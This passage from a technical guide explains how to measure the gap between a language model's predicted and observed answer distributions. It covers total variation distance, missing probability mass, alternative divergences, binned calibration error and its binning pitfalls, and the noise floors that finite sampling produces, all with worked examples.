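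These methods can disagree about which model is better. Suppose two models each answer a two-option question and a ten-option question. Model A's absolute errors sum to 0.40 on the two-option question and 0.20 on the ten-option question, while Model B's absolute errors sum to 0.20 and 0.60.

| Method | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the total variation distances | 0.15 | 0.20 | A |
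| Average the two mean category errors | 0.11 | 0.08 | B |
| Pool all 12 categories | 0.050 | 0.067 | A |

Model B has more total error, but most of it is on the ten-option question. The second method divides the error on that question by ten and the error on the two-option question by two, so a misplaced point on the two-option question counts five times as much.

Pooling divides every absolute error by 12, whichever question it comes from, so it doesn't give the longer question too much weight, even though that question supplies ten of the 12 categories. On a given set of questions, pooling therefore always ranks models in the same order as the average total variation distance. The size of the pooled error still depends on how many categories there are, so pooled results from different benchmarks are not comparable. The average total variation distance avoids this problem.

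Whichever method they use, researchers should take the absolute values of the errors before averaging over questions. If a model overestimates "yes" by 20 points on one question and underestimates it by 20 on the next, the signed errors average to zero. Some of this cancellation also occurs in measures that group probabilities into bins and average within each bin.

An average distance is also hard to interpret without a baseline. On the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, the average distance is 0.363 when every option gets the same probability and 0.712 when the most common human answer gets all of it. An average of 0.30 would therefore be only slightly better than assigning equal probabilities.

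*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets of human answers, includes the baseline in its score. The basic form of the score is 100 × (1 − the model's distance / the distance of an even guess), so a perfect prediction scores 100 and an even guess scores 0. In the animal example, an even guess is off by 0.267 and the stated distribution by 0.20, so the score is 25.

When the correct distribution is even, the even guess has no error, so this formula divides by zero. Nearly even distributions can produce extreme scores. If the correct split is 51/49 and a model states 55/45, the model is off by only 0.04, but the even guess is off by 0.01, so the score is −300. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the even guess's average error over the whole dataset. They also use at most 500 questions from each dataset, which limits how much the largest datasets influence the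 overall average.

### When the probabilities do not total 1

The halving works only if both distributions have the same total. Suppose the observed frequencies are again 60% "cat", 30% "bear" and 10% "bat", but the model states 60%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 90%. The result depends on what the researcher does about the missing 10%.

| Treatment | "cat" | "bear" | "bat" | Other | Half the sum of absolute errors |
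|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the numbers alone | 60% | 20% | 10% | none | 5 points |
| Rescale to 100% | 66.7% | 22.2% | 11.1% | none | 7.8 points |
| Add an "other" category | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10 points |

The 5 points in the first row understate the total variation distance, because the sum was halved even though it counts the misplaced points only once. "Bear" is 10 points too low, but no category is too high.

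Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, shows how misleading this can be. He gave the small model Llama 3.2 1B questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read", and compared its answers with those of 100 people. In one test, he calculated the model's probabilities only for the answers the people had given, and these were nearly always close to zero. Because the human shares sum to 1, half the sum of absolute errors was about 0.5, which looks like a half-correct prediction although the model would almost never have given any of those answers. With an "other" category for the remaining probability, the distance would have been close to 1.

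Jo points out that total variation distance is not the most suitable measure for such numbers. If the reference distribution covers only the listed answers, as it does here, adding half of the missing probability corrects the result, in this case from 0.5 to 1. Further training on human answers moved more of the model's probability onto the listed answers, and the uncorrected average fell to 0.45. That figure still understates the distance, because the model's probabilities for those answers still added up to far less than 1.

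In a second test, Jo generated 100 answers per question, grouped those with similar meanings, and rescaled the groups' probabilities to sum to 1. The distance was 1 on about 30% of questions, because none of the model's answers matched a human one. After the extra training, this happened on 20% of new questions.

Rescaling is reasonable when the model's written percentages don't add up to 100 because of rounding or poor arithmetic. It is riskier with token probabilities, because the missing probability usually belongs to other replies the model might give. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) rescales the probabilities of four answer options but also records their original total. Recording the total is good practice because a rescaled 60/40 split could come from probabilities of 0.594 and 0.396 or from 0.006 and 0.004. In the second case, the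 model would give one of these two answers in only 1% of runs.

Some researchers exclude cases with too much missing probability. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the valid answers among the five most likely tokens, and leaves out cases with a total below 0.90 from analyses that need the full distribution. This avoids guessing at the missing values, but it is more likely to exclude cases where the model spreads its answers over many values than cases where it nearly always gives the same one. The remaining cases therefore make the model's answers look less varied than they are.

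*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) fills the gaps instead. If an option is not among the 20 most likely tokens, the researchers give it a share of the leftover probability and then rescale the total to 1. If they find no usable probability for any option, they give every option the same probability, so the distance for that question reflects their assumption rather than the model.

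A total above 1 often means that the researcher has counted the same probability more than once. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a test in which several options began with the same token. Adding the first-token probability once for every option gave a median total of 4.985, but counting each token once gave 0.997. Rescaling the total to 1 would hide this error. If five options share a first token with a probability of 0.997, rescaling gives each option 20%, as if the model had no preference among them.

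Probabilities can also add up to more or less than 1 when the researcher asks about each category separately. *Beyond Calibration* tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, on texts with three possible labels. When asked about one label at a time, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, read from the first token, they added up to 0.71.

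The researchers also asked each model to choose among all three labels in a single question. Jev's probabilities for the same label differed by an average of 0.091 between the single question and the separate questions, and by 0.096 after rescaling. For Qwen, rescaling reduced the difference from 0.131 to 0.085. So rescaled answers to separate questions can't replace asking about all the categories together.

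### Choosing another distance

Total variation distance is a good default for unordered categories because it is measured in percentage points of probability, but other measures are better for some purposes. The table applies five of them to the first example, in which the model's estimates were 80%, 15% and 5% and the observed frequencies were 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Largest possible value |
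|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | half the sum of absolute errors | 0.20 | 1 |
| Squared-error index | square root of half the sum of squared errors | 0.18 | 1 |
| Largest single error | largest absolute error in any category | 0.20 | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | sum of f × ln(f/s) | 0.105 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | explained below | 0.19 | 1 |

**Squared error** gives large errors more weight. Gallagher compares two elections. In the first, two parties' seat shares differ from their vote shares by 4 points each. In the second, eight parties' shares differ by 1 point each. The Loosemore–Hanby index is 4 for both elections, but the squared-error index is 4 for the first and 2 for the second. Squared error is the right choice if one large error matters more than several small ones with the same total. According to Democratic Audit, most political scientists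 prefer the squared-error index for this reason.

Its drawback is that completely wrong predictions can get different scores. *Disproportionality is Sensitive to the Number of Parties* (2026) proves that the index's maximum depends on how the votes are divided, and the same is true for a model's answers. If a model divides its answers evenly between two categories but predicts a third category with 100% probability, the index is 0.87. If it divides them evenly among ten categories but predicts an eleventh with 100% probability, the index is 0.74. The total variation distance is 1 in both cases.

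Squared error also has an advantage when a researcher scores predictions against individual answers instead of frequencies. Suppose the second letter of a model's output is "a" in 70% of runs, and each run counts as 1 if the letter is "a" and 0 otherwise. If the model correctly predicts 70%, the average absolute error is 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). If it predicts 100%, the average is only 0.30, so absolute error is lower for the exaggerated prediction. Average squared error is lower for the correct prediction, at 0.21 compared with 0.30 for the exaggerated one.

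**The largest single error** is useful when every category has to meet a standard, such as no estimate being off by more than 0.05. It can understate errors that are spread over many categories. If a model's estimates are 0.05 too high in five categories and 0.05 too low in five others, the largest error is 0.05 but the total variation distance is 0.25.

**Kullback–Leibler divergence** depends on the ratio between the observed and stated probabilities, so it is sensitive to errors about rare answers. Gallagher gives an electoral example of why ratios can matter. A party with 50.1% of the votes and 55% of the seats has a surplus of 4.9 points, and so does a party with 0.1% of the votes and 5% of the seats. But the first has 1.1 times its fair share of seats, while the second has 50 times its fair share. Similarly, if a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of runs but predicts 0.1%, the total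 variation distance may be only 0.049, although the observed rate is 50 times the predicted rate.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any category that occurs. Suppose a model states 65% "cat", 35% "bear" and 0% "bat", and the observed frequencies are 60%, 30% and 10%. The total variation distance is only 0.10, but the divergence is infinite, and it would be infinite even if "bat" had come up once in a million runs. Models that write round percentages can easily produce such zeros.

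Researchers sometimes replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends on the number they choose. In this example, "bat" contributes 0.23 to the divergence if the replacement is 1%, and 0.69 if it is 0.01%. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) recommends total variation distance partly because it can still be estimated when the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. The divergence also changes if the two distributions swap places. In the first example, it is 0.105 in one direction and 0.092 in the other.

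**Jensen–Shannon divergence** avoids both problems. It averages the two distributions, calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from that average, and takes the mean. Any category that occurs in either distribution has a positive probability in the average, so the result is always finite. With logarithms to base 2, its maximum is 1 instead of 0.69. Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, use the square root of this base-2 version, the Jensen–Shannon distance in the table. It suits researchers who want some sensitivity to ratios without infinite values, but a result of 0.19 has no simple meaning in percentage points. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports total variation distance alongside the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences, so readers can see whether a result depends on the measure.

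**Wasserstein distance** is for categories with a natural order. Suppose a model rates a film 4 out of 5 in 60% of runs and 5 out of 5 in the rest. Two predictions correctly give a rating of 5 a probability of 40%, but give a rating of 4 only 40%. The first puts the remaining 20% on a rating of 3, and the second puts it on a rating of 1. Both have a total variation distance of 0.20, although the second is further from the model's ratings. Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability that has to move by how far it has to move, so the first prediction scores 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 and the second 0.20 × 3 = 0.60.

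For more complicated cases, one can add up the probabilities from the lowest category upwards and compare the running totals. In the second prediction, the running totals are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and the observed totals are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 1. The absolute differences sum to 0.60, as before.

Jo uses Wasserstein distance for opinion surveys and total variation distance for *Family Feud*, where the answers have no order. One of his survey questions asks how much priority the government should give to education spending, with the options "a top priority", "an important, but not a top priority", "a lower priority" and "should not be done", which count as 1, 2, 3 and 4. Moving an answer from the third option to the fourth counts the same as moving it from the first to the second, though many people would consider it a bigger change. An option such as "don't know" has no place on the scale,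 so the researcher has to report it separately. The maximum distance also grows with the length of the scale, so a researcher averaging over questions with four and ten ordered options should first divide their distances by 3 and 9 respectively.

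## Mean absolute deviation over probability bins

The measures so far compare two distributions for one question at a time. Binder and colleagues instead pooled probabilities from 1,000 prompts, sorted them into bins, and compared the average observed and predicted probabilities in each bin. This measure is a binned mean absolute deviation, or *binned MAD*. Several of its weaknesses come from its origin as a measure of calibration.

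### The original formula

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer arithmetic questions and state its confidence in each answer, for example "61%". Each answer is simply right or wrong, so one question cannot show whether 61% was a suitable confidence. The researchers therefore sorted the answers by confidence and divided them into K bins with equal numbers of answers. (K is now the number of bins, not the number of categories.) The accuracy of a bin is the share of its answers that are correct, and the score is:

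- MAD = (1/K) × the sum over bins of |accuracy − mean confidence|

Suppose a model answers six questions with confidences of 20%, 30%, 40%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and we put the first three answers in one bin and the last three in another. If one answer in the first bin is correct, the bin's accuracy is 33% and its mean confidence is 30%, a gap of 3 percentage points. If two answers in the second bin are correct, the accuracy is 67% and the mean confidence is 80%, a gap of 13 points. The MAD is the average of the two gaps, about 8 points.

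This formula compares confidence with correctness, not with how often the model gives an answer.

The equal-count bins come from *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* (Nguyen and O'Connor, 2015). Earlier studies usually divided the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width. Language-processing models give many probabilities near 0 or 1, so the middle bins contained few cases and their averages were unreliable. Equal-count bins are wider where there are fewer cases.

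### The version for a model's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues replaced correctness with the model's observed behaviour. Their procedure has six steps, shown here with the animal prompt:

1. Sample answers to the original prompt and to the question about it. In 20 runs, the model might answer "cat" 12 times, "bear" 6 times and "bat" twice. When asked for the second letter of its answer 20 times, it might reply "a" 16 times and "e" 4 times.
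2. Group the answers by the property in question, which here is the second letter.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group. This gives the observed probabilities, 0.70 for "a" and 0.30 for "e".
4. Sort the observed probabilities from all the prompts into equal-sized bins.
5. In each bin, average the observed probabilities, then average the predicted probabilities for the same categories. The animal prompt supplies two pairs, 0.70 observed with 0.80 predicted, and 0.30 observed with 0.20 predicted.
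6. Take the absolute difference between the two averages in each bin, and average these differences over the bins.

As a formula:

- binned MAD = (1/K) × the sum over bins of |mean observed probability − mean predicted probability|

"Equal-sized" could mean that the bins cover equal ranges of probability or contain equal numbers of pairs. Both kinds are common, according to *h-calibration* (2025). Lin and colleagues used equal numbers, so Binder and colleagues may have too, but the six steps don't specify which kind they used.

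The steps also don't specify what to do with a letter that the model predicts but never outputs. Suppose the observed split is 70% "a" and 30% "e", and the predictions are 60% "a", 20% "e" and 20% "o". If the researcher includes only letters that occurred, they leave out the largest error, which is on "o".

### A worked example

The table has six pairs of probabilities, each for one category from a different prompt. They fall into the same three bins whether we use equal widths or equal counts.

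| Observed | Predicted | Mean observed | Mean predicted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.40, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.80, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

The binned MAD is (0 + 0.10 + 0.20)/3 = 0.10. Without bins, the average of the six absolute errors is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.30)/6 = 0.167.

The whole difference comes from the first bin. One prediction there is 0.20 too high and the other is 0.20 too low, so the errors cancel when averaged. In each of the other bins, both errors have the same sign, so they don't cancel. When the bins contain equal numbers of pairs, the binned MAD is less than or equal to the unbinned error.

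Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that a researcher who sees only two models' scores cannot tell whether the better-scoring model's probabilities are more accurate or its errors cancel more.

Correcting a prediction can make the binned MAD worse. If the model had correctly predicted 0.20 for the second pair instead of 0.00, the mean prediction in the first bin would have been 0.25. The gap in that bin would have risen from 0 to 0.10, and the binned MAD from 0.10 to 0.133, even though the unbinned error would have fallen from 0.167 to 0.133.

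This is why Lin and colleagues warn that their MAD is not a *proper scoring rule*. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster cannot improve its expected score by stating a probability other than the one it believes. With binned MAD, a forecaster that knows it overestimated one probability can improve its score by underestimating another in the same bin.

### Cancellation within a single prompt

Cancellation is a bigger problem when several categories from the same prompt enter the calculation. Suppose a model answers "heads" in half of its runs and "tails" in the other half, but predicts 90% heads and 10% tails. Both observed probabilities are 0.50, so both pairs go into the same equal-width bin, and their errors of +0.40 and −0.40 cancel. The errors would cancel for any prediction that adds up to 100%.

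A prompt's errors sum to zero across all its categories, so a prompt whose categories all fall into one bin adds nothing to that bin's total error. The total variation distance for the coin prompt is 0.40.

Long lists of categories can cause the same problem in equal-count bins. Suppose a researcher includes all 26 letters for each of 1,000 prompts, but the model gives or predicts only two of them on each prompt. Of the 26,000 pairs, 24,000 have predicted and observed probabilities of zero. If we divide the pairs into ten bins of 2,600, the first nine contain only zeros. The tenth contains every letter the model gave or predicted, so the errors cancel and the binned MAD is zero whatever probabilities the model predicted for those letters.

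Nixon and colleagues describe a related problem in image classifiers, where many tiny probabilities can dominate a score. They suggest including only predictions above a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001. For self-predictions, it is safer to keep a pair if either the predicted or the observed probability is above the threshold. Checking only the observed probability would exclude a letter that the model predicts it will give half the time but never gives, while checking only the predicted probability would exclude an answer that the model often gives but never predicts.

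### Sorting by behaviour or by prediction

Lin and colleagues sorted cases by the model's stated confidence, but Binder and colleagues sorted them by what the model did. The choice affects which errors the score can detect.

Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 20% of runs on one prompt and 80% on another, and predicts 50% for both. If we bin the prompts by predicted probability, both fall in the same bin. The average prediction and the average observed probability are both 50%, so the gap is zero. If we bin them by observed probability, they fall in separate bins, each with a gap of 30 points.

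Now suppose that the model gives the answer in 50% of runs on both prompts, but predicts 20% for one and 80% for the other. Sorting by prediction gives a gap of 30 points in each bin, and sorting by behaviour gives zero. It is easy to calculate both scores, and doing so helps because sorting by prediction can miss predictions that vary too little from prompt to prompt, while sorting by behaviour can miss those that vary too much.

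Sorting by behaviour helps when two models predict the behaviour of a third, because the bins are the same for both predictors. But observed frequencies from a few runs are noisy. A pair may land in a high bin partly because the answer came up unusually often by chance, which biases the comparison.

Ties can also affect the result. With 20 runs per prompt, an observed frequency can take only 21 values, so many pairs are tied, and equal-count bins may have to separate them. In the worked example, two predictions are 0.60. If we sort the six pairs by prediction into three bins of two, one of these pairs must go into the middle bin and the other into the top bin. The binned MAD is 0.10 if the pair with an observed probability of 0.50 goes into the middle bin, but 0.033 if the other one does. Researchers should therefore keep tied pairs together, even if this makes the bins slightly unequal.

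### The number of bins and their weights

The score also depends on how many bins there are. For the six pairs in the worked example, sorted by behaviour into bins with equal counts, the results are:

| Number of bins | Pairs per bin | Binned MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.167 |

Using fewer bins makes calibration look better than it is because more errors cancel within each bin. Using more bins makes it look worse because each bin holds fewer pairs, so random variation has a greater effect on the averages. Nguyen and O'Connor call the choice of bin size "a major unsolved issue" because of these opposite biases.

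*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method called ECESweep to choose the number of bins automatically. The method adds bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next, on the assumption that a fall is probably due to noise. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but two models may get different numbers of bins. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023) found that, for well-calibrated predictions, the scores it tested grew with the square root of the number of bins. It recommends comparing scores only when the binning is identical.

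The formula's plain average gives every bin the same weight. With equal-count bins, every pair also gets the same weight, but with equal-width bins, a few pairs can strongly influence the result. Suppose there are two bins, split at an observed probability of 0.5. The lower bin has 95 pairs and a gap of 0.02 between their averages, and the upper bin has five pairs and a gap of 0.40. The binned MAD is (0.02 + 0.40)/2 = 0.21. Weighting the bins by their number of pairs gives 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.039.

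*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends weighting by count because the result is more stable. But the weighted score mostly reflects rare answers, and a researcher may well care most about the five pairs above 0.5, which are the model's dominant answers. If the two averages are far apart, it is best to report both.

### Good scores for uninformative predictions

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about individual cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that if 70% of a model's answers are correct, stating 70% confidence every time gives zero error when cases are grouped by confidence. *AugMix* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that guesses at random and assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes. On a four-option quiz, it would state about 25% confidence and be right about 25% of the time.

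This happened in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction, then tested it on other kinds of questions. They compared the model with a baseline that gave every answer the same confidence, set to the value that had worked best on the training questions.

| Test questions | Method | MAD | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication and division | Trained GPT-3 | 19.0 | 15.5 |
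| Multiplication and division | Same confidence for every answer | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Questions with several correct answers | Trained GPT-3 | 16.4 | 22.0 |
| Questions with several correct answers | Same confidence for every answer | 31.1 | 34.1 |

All scores are percentages, and lower is better. On multiplication and division, the constant-confidence baseline had less than half the MAD of the trained model, although their mean squared errors were almost equal. Lin and colleagues explain that the baseline's MAD is just the difference in GPT-3's accuracy between the training and test questions. That difference was small because the two sets were about equally difficult for GPT-3. The baseline did far worse on the questions with several correct answers, which were much easier for GPT-3.

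When pairs are sorted by behaviour, a constant prediction scores badly if the behaviour varies. In the worked example, predicting the average observed probability of 0.483 for every pair gives a binned MAD of 0.244, compared with 0.10 for the model's own predictions. But if a model picks an even number in about 80% of runs on every prompt, a constant prediction of 80% scores almost perfectly. A good score on such a task shows only that the predictions match the model's average behaviour.

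Mean squared error, called the *Brier score* when the outcomes are yes or no, is a proper scoring rule and does distinguish informative predictions from uninformative ones. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The model is perfectly calibrated if it states 70% for every question, and also if it states 90% for the easy ones and 50% for the hard ones. The Brier score is 0.21 in the first case (0.7 × 0.3) and 0.17 in the second (the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5).

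Nguyen and O'Connor show how to split the Brier score into two parts. The first is a squared calibration error, which is zero for both sets of predictions here. The second, *refinement*, is lower when the predictions separate likely events from unlikely ones, and it accounts for the whole difference between 0.21 and 0.17. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends reporting the calibration part because it is "binning-free". Its definition uses no bins, but estimating the calibration part requires grouping similar predictions unless the same values recur many times. Only the total Brier score can be computed without any grouping.

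### Expected, per-class and adaptive calibration error

Calibration researchers more often use the *expected calibration error*. In the version that Nixon and colleagues describe, they consider only the class to which the classifier assigns the highest probability. They sort these top probabilities into bins of equal width, take the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. If the K bins have equal counts instead, each weight is 1/K and the formula is the same as the MAD of Lin and colleagues.

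Expected calibration error covers only the top class, so it would not detect mistakes about a model's second or third most common answer. Nixon and colleagues propose two scores that cover every class. Both calculate the error for each class separately before averaging, but they divide the probabilities into bins differently.

| Score | Probabilities included | Bins | How the gaps are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
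| Expected calibration error | top class only | equal width | weighted by count |
| Static (per-class) calibration error | every class, separately | equal width | weighted by count, then averaged over classes |
| Adaptive calibration error | every class, separately | equal count | plain average over classes and bins |
| MAD of Lin and colleagues | confidence in the given answer | equal count | plain average |
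| Binned MAD of Binder and colleagues | observed categories, pooled | "equal-sized", by observed probability | plain average |

Per-class scores can be adapted to self-prediction by replacing accuracy with the observed frequency of each category. Scoring each category separately prevents errors about different categories from cancelling. Suppose that, across many similar prompts, a model's second letter is "a" in 40% of runs, "e" in 40% and "o" in 20%, but the model always predicts 50%, 30% and 20%. If we pool the letters and "a" and "e" share a bin, the gap is zero because their predicted and observed frequencies both average 40%. If we score each letter separately, the gaps are 10 points for "a", 10 for "e" and zero for "o".

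The choice between pooled and separate classes can reverse a conclusion. Nixon and colleagues tested two versions of *histogram binning*, which corrects a classifier's probabilities by replacing each one with the accuracy of similar predictions on other data. One version pooled all the classes, and the other made a separate correction for each class. These are the results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

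| | No correction | Pooled correction | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| Per-class version | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

Measured by expected calibration error, the pooled correction removed 78% of the error, and the separate corrections increased it. Measured by the per-class version, both methods helped, and the separate corrections helped more. Each method beat the other on the score that grouped the data the same way it did. Nixon and colleagues recommend scoring each class separately and using equal-count bins, partly because the ranking of methods then changed less when they varied the number of bins.

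Per-class scores need enough data for every class. If a letter comes up on only 15 prompts, dividing them into ten bins leaves one or two prompts per bin. In that case it is better to use two or three bins, or to combine the rare letters into one category and say so.

### Whether bins are needed at all

Lin and colleagues needed bins because each question had only one outcome, right or wrong. With repeated runs, a researcher can compare the predicted probability for each prompt directly with its observed frequency. *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* considers the equivalent solution for ordinary calibration, collecting several labels for each case.

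Binning does reduce the effect of sampling noise. With only 20 runs per prompt, even a perfect prediction will usually differ somewhat from the observed frequency, and these random errors tend to cancel when we average many pairs in a bin. The unbinned error includes all of them, so it is too high when there are few runs. But real errors can also cancel within a bin, which makes the binned error too low.

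A researcher with only one run per prompt can also use rankECE, which Chatterjee and Barber (2026) propose in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. It sorts the cases by predicted probability and computes each case's error as the outcome (1 or 0) minus the prediction. It then multiplies each error by the next one in the list, adds up the products and divides by the number of cases. If a model's predictions around 0.7 are consistently too high, neighbouring errors are negative more often than the predictions imply, and their product is positive on average. If the model is calibrated, the positive and negative products balance out.

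Chatterjee and Barber prove that, with at least four cases, the expected value of the rankECE is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model, whereas a binned score can be zero even for a badly calibrated one. Because the rankECE measures only calibration, a constant prediction at the right average would also have an expected score of zero.

### Calibration curves

A calibration curve is a graph with one point for each bin. In the version Binder and colleagues use, the horizontal axis is the mean observed probability and the vertical axis is the mean predicted probability. If the two means are equal in every bin, all the points lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The binned MAD is the average vertical distance between the points and this diagonal.

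The worked example gives the points (0.15, 0.15), (0.45, 0.55) and (0.85, 0.65). The second is above the diagonal because the model overestimates answers of medium frequency, and the third is below because it underestimates its most common answers. The score of 0.10 contains none of this information, since it would be the same if both errors were reversed.

Many calibration curves have the axes the other way round. Nguyen and O'Connor put the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical, so a point above the diagonal means the prediction was too low. Comparing curves from different papers therefore requires checking the axes first.

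A curve is also more useful if it shows how many pairs each point represents. Lin and colleagues do this with marker size. With equal-count bins, the spacing of the points gives similar information, because points are closer together where there are more pairs. Like the score, though, a curve can hide errors that cancel out within a bin. The point at (0.15, 0.15) lies exactly on the diagonal although both predictions behind it are wrong. It helps to plot the individual pairs in a lighter colour behind the curve.

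### Other meanings of "MAD"

In general statistics, the mean absolute deviation is the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. For the six observed probabilities in the worked example, it is 0.25. It measures how spread out those probabilities are and does not depend on the predictions. The abbreviation MAD also stands for the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median and equals 0.30 for these numbers.

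Even calibration research defines "MAD" in more than one way. Lin and colleagues cite *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which measures a "MAD Calibration Error" with about 100 cases per bin. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) expands the abbreviation as "Mean Absolute Value" and weights the bins by count, whereas Lin and colleagues use a plain average. The two methods give the same result only if all the bins have equal counts.

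The names of other calibration metrics don't reliably identify a single formula either. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that a widely used program calculates static calibration error differently from the paper that introduced it. Researchers should therefore publish their formula and code, and state whether scores are fractions or percentage points, since 0.10 and 10 can be the same result.

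### What to report with the score

A binned MAD is only reproducible if the report specifies:

- the number of bins, and whether they have equal widths or equal counts
- whether the pairs are sorted by observed or predicted probability
- how the bins are weighted, and how ties and empty bins are handled
- which categories are included, and whether they are pooled

The mean absolute deviation depends on whether the average includes empty bins. If we divide the worked example into five equal-width bins, the fourth bin, from 0.6 to 0.8, is empty. The other four have gaps of 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20. Dividing their sum by the four occupied bins gives 0.175, but dividing by all five gives 0.14. The 0.175 figure is higher than the unbinned error of 0.167 because the bins containing one pair have the same weight as those containing two.

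The most important addition is an error computed without bins, preferably the total variation distance for each prompt, averaged over prompts. If it is much larger than the binned MAD, either real errors are cancelling within bins or there are too few runs per prompt. Repeating the calculation with different numbers of bins shows whether a difference between two models depends on the number of bins. The largest gap in any bin shows whether one probability range is predicted badly despite a low average error.

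A researcher should also report the score of a baseline that predicts the same distribution for every prompt, based on the model's average behaviour on other prompts. If the unbinned error of the model's self-predictions is no lower than the baseline's, the predictions may reflect only the model's general tendencies, not how it would answer the particular prompt.

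## How much disagreement sampling noise alone produces

Suppose a model answers "cat" with probability 60%, "bear" with 30% and "bat" with 10%, and predicts exactly these probabilities. If a researcher runs the prompt 20 times, the total variation distance between the predicted and observed distributions is zero only if the model answers "cat" 12 times, "bear" 6 times and "bat" twice. That happens in about 6% of experiments. In the other 94%, the distance is positive even though the prediction is perfect, because the observed frequencies differ by chance from the model's true probabilities. Averaging the distances over many questions doesn't remove this error, because they are never negative and so can't cancel.

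The *noise floor* is the average distance that finite sampling produces when the two distributions are identical. We need to compare a measured distance with the noise floor to interpret it.

### Calculating the floor

Let q be the true probability of a category and f its observed frequency in n independent runs. The number of times the answer comes up follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n flips of a weighted coin. Over many experiments f averages q, and its standard deviation is √(q(1−q)/n). Unless n is small or q is close to 0 or 1, f roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Multiplying the two gives:

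- expected absolute error ≈ √(2q(1−q)/(πn))

To get the floor for the total variation distance, we add these errors over the categories and halve the sum. The errors depend on each other, because an extra "cat" means one fewer of some other answer, but the average of their sum still equals the sum of their averages.

| | "cat" | "bear" | "bat" | Noise floor (half the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 runs | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.11 |
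| 200 runs | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.035 |

Halving the floor takes four times as many runs.

The approximation is good enough here. For 20 runs of the animal prompt, it gives a floor of 0.111, and the exact floor is 0.109. The exact formula, which Abraham de Moivre discovered in the 18th century and Mattner gives, is 2q(1−q) times the probability of the most likely count in n − 1 runs.

The approximation fails for very rare or very common answers, as *A sharp estimate of the binomial mean absolute deviation with applications* points out. If an answer has a probability of 0.1%, the approximate average error over 20 runs is 0.0056, but the exact average is 0.0020. The answer never appears in 98% of experiments, and the error in those is 0.001.

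### When both distributions come from samples

The floor is higher if the researcher also estimates the prediction by counting replies. The variances of two independent frequencies add, so with n runs of the original prompt and m runs of the prediction prompt, 1/n in the formula becomes 1/n + 1/m. If n and m are equal, the floor rises by a factor of √2. In the animal example, the floor is 0.16 with 20 runs of each prompt.

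Binder and colleagues used 20 runs each for the model's outputs and its predictions. If a model's second letter is "a" 70% of the time and its single-letter predictions are also "a" 70% of the time, the shares of "a" observed in two samples of that size still differ by about 12 percentage points on average.

Sampling one side much more than the other is inefficient. With 200 runs of the animal prompt and 20 predictions, the noise floor is 0.12. Dividing the same 220 calls equally between the two lowers it to 0.067.

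### More categories raise the floor

If all K categories are equally likely, the floor for the total variation distance is approximately √((K−1)/(2πn)):

| Equally likely categories | 20 runs | 200 runs | 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 26 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

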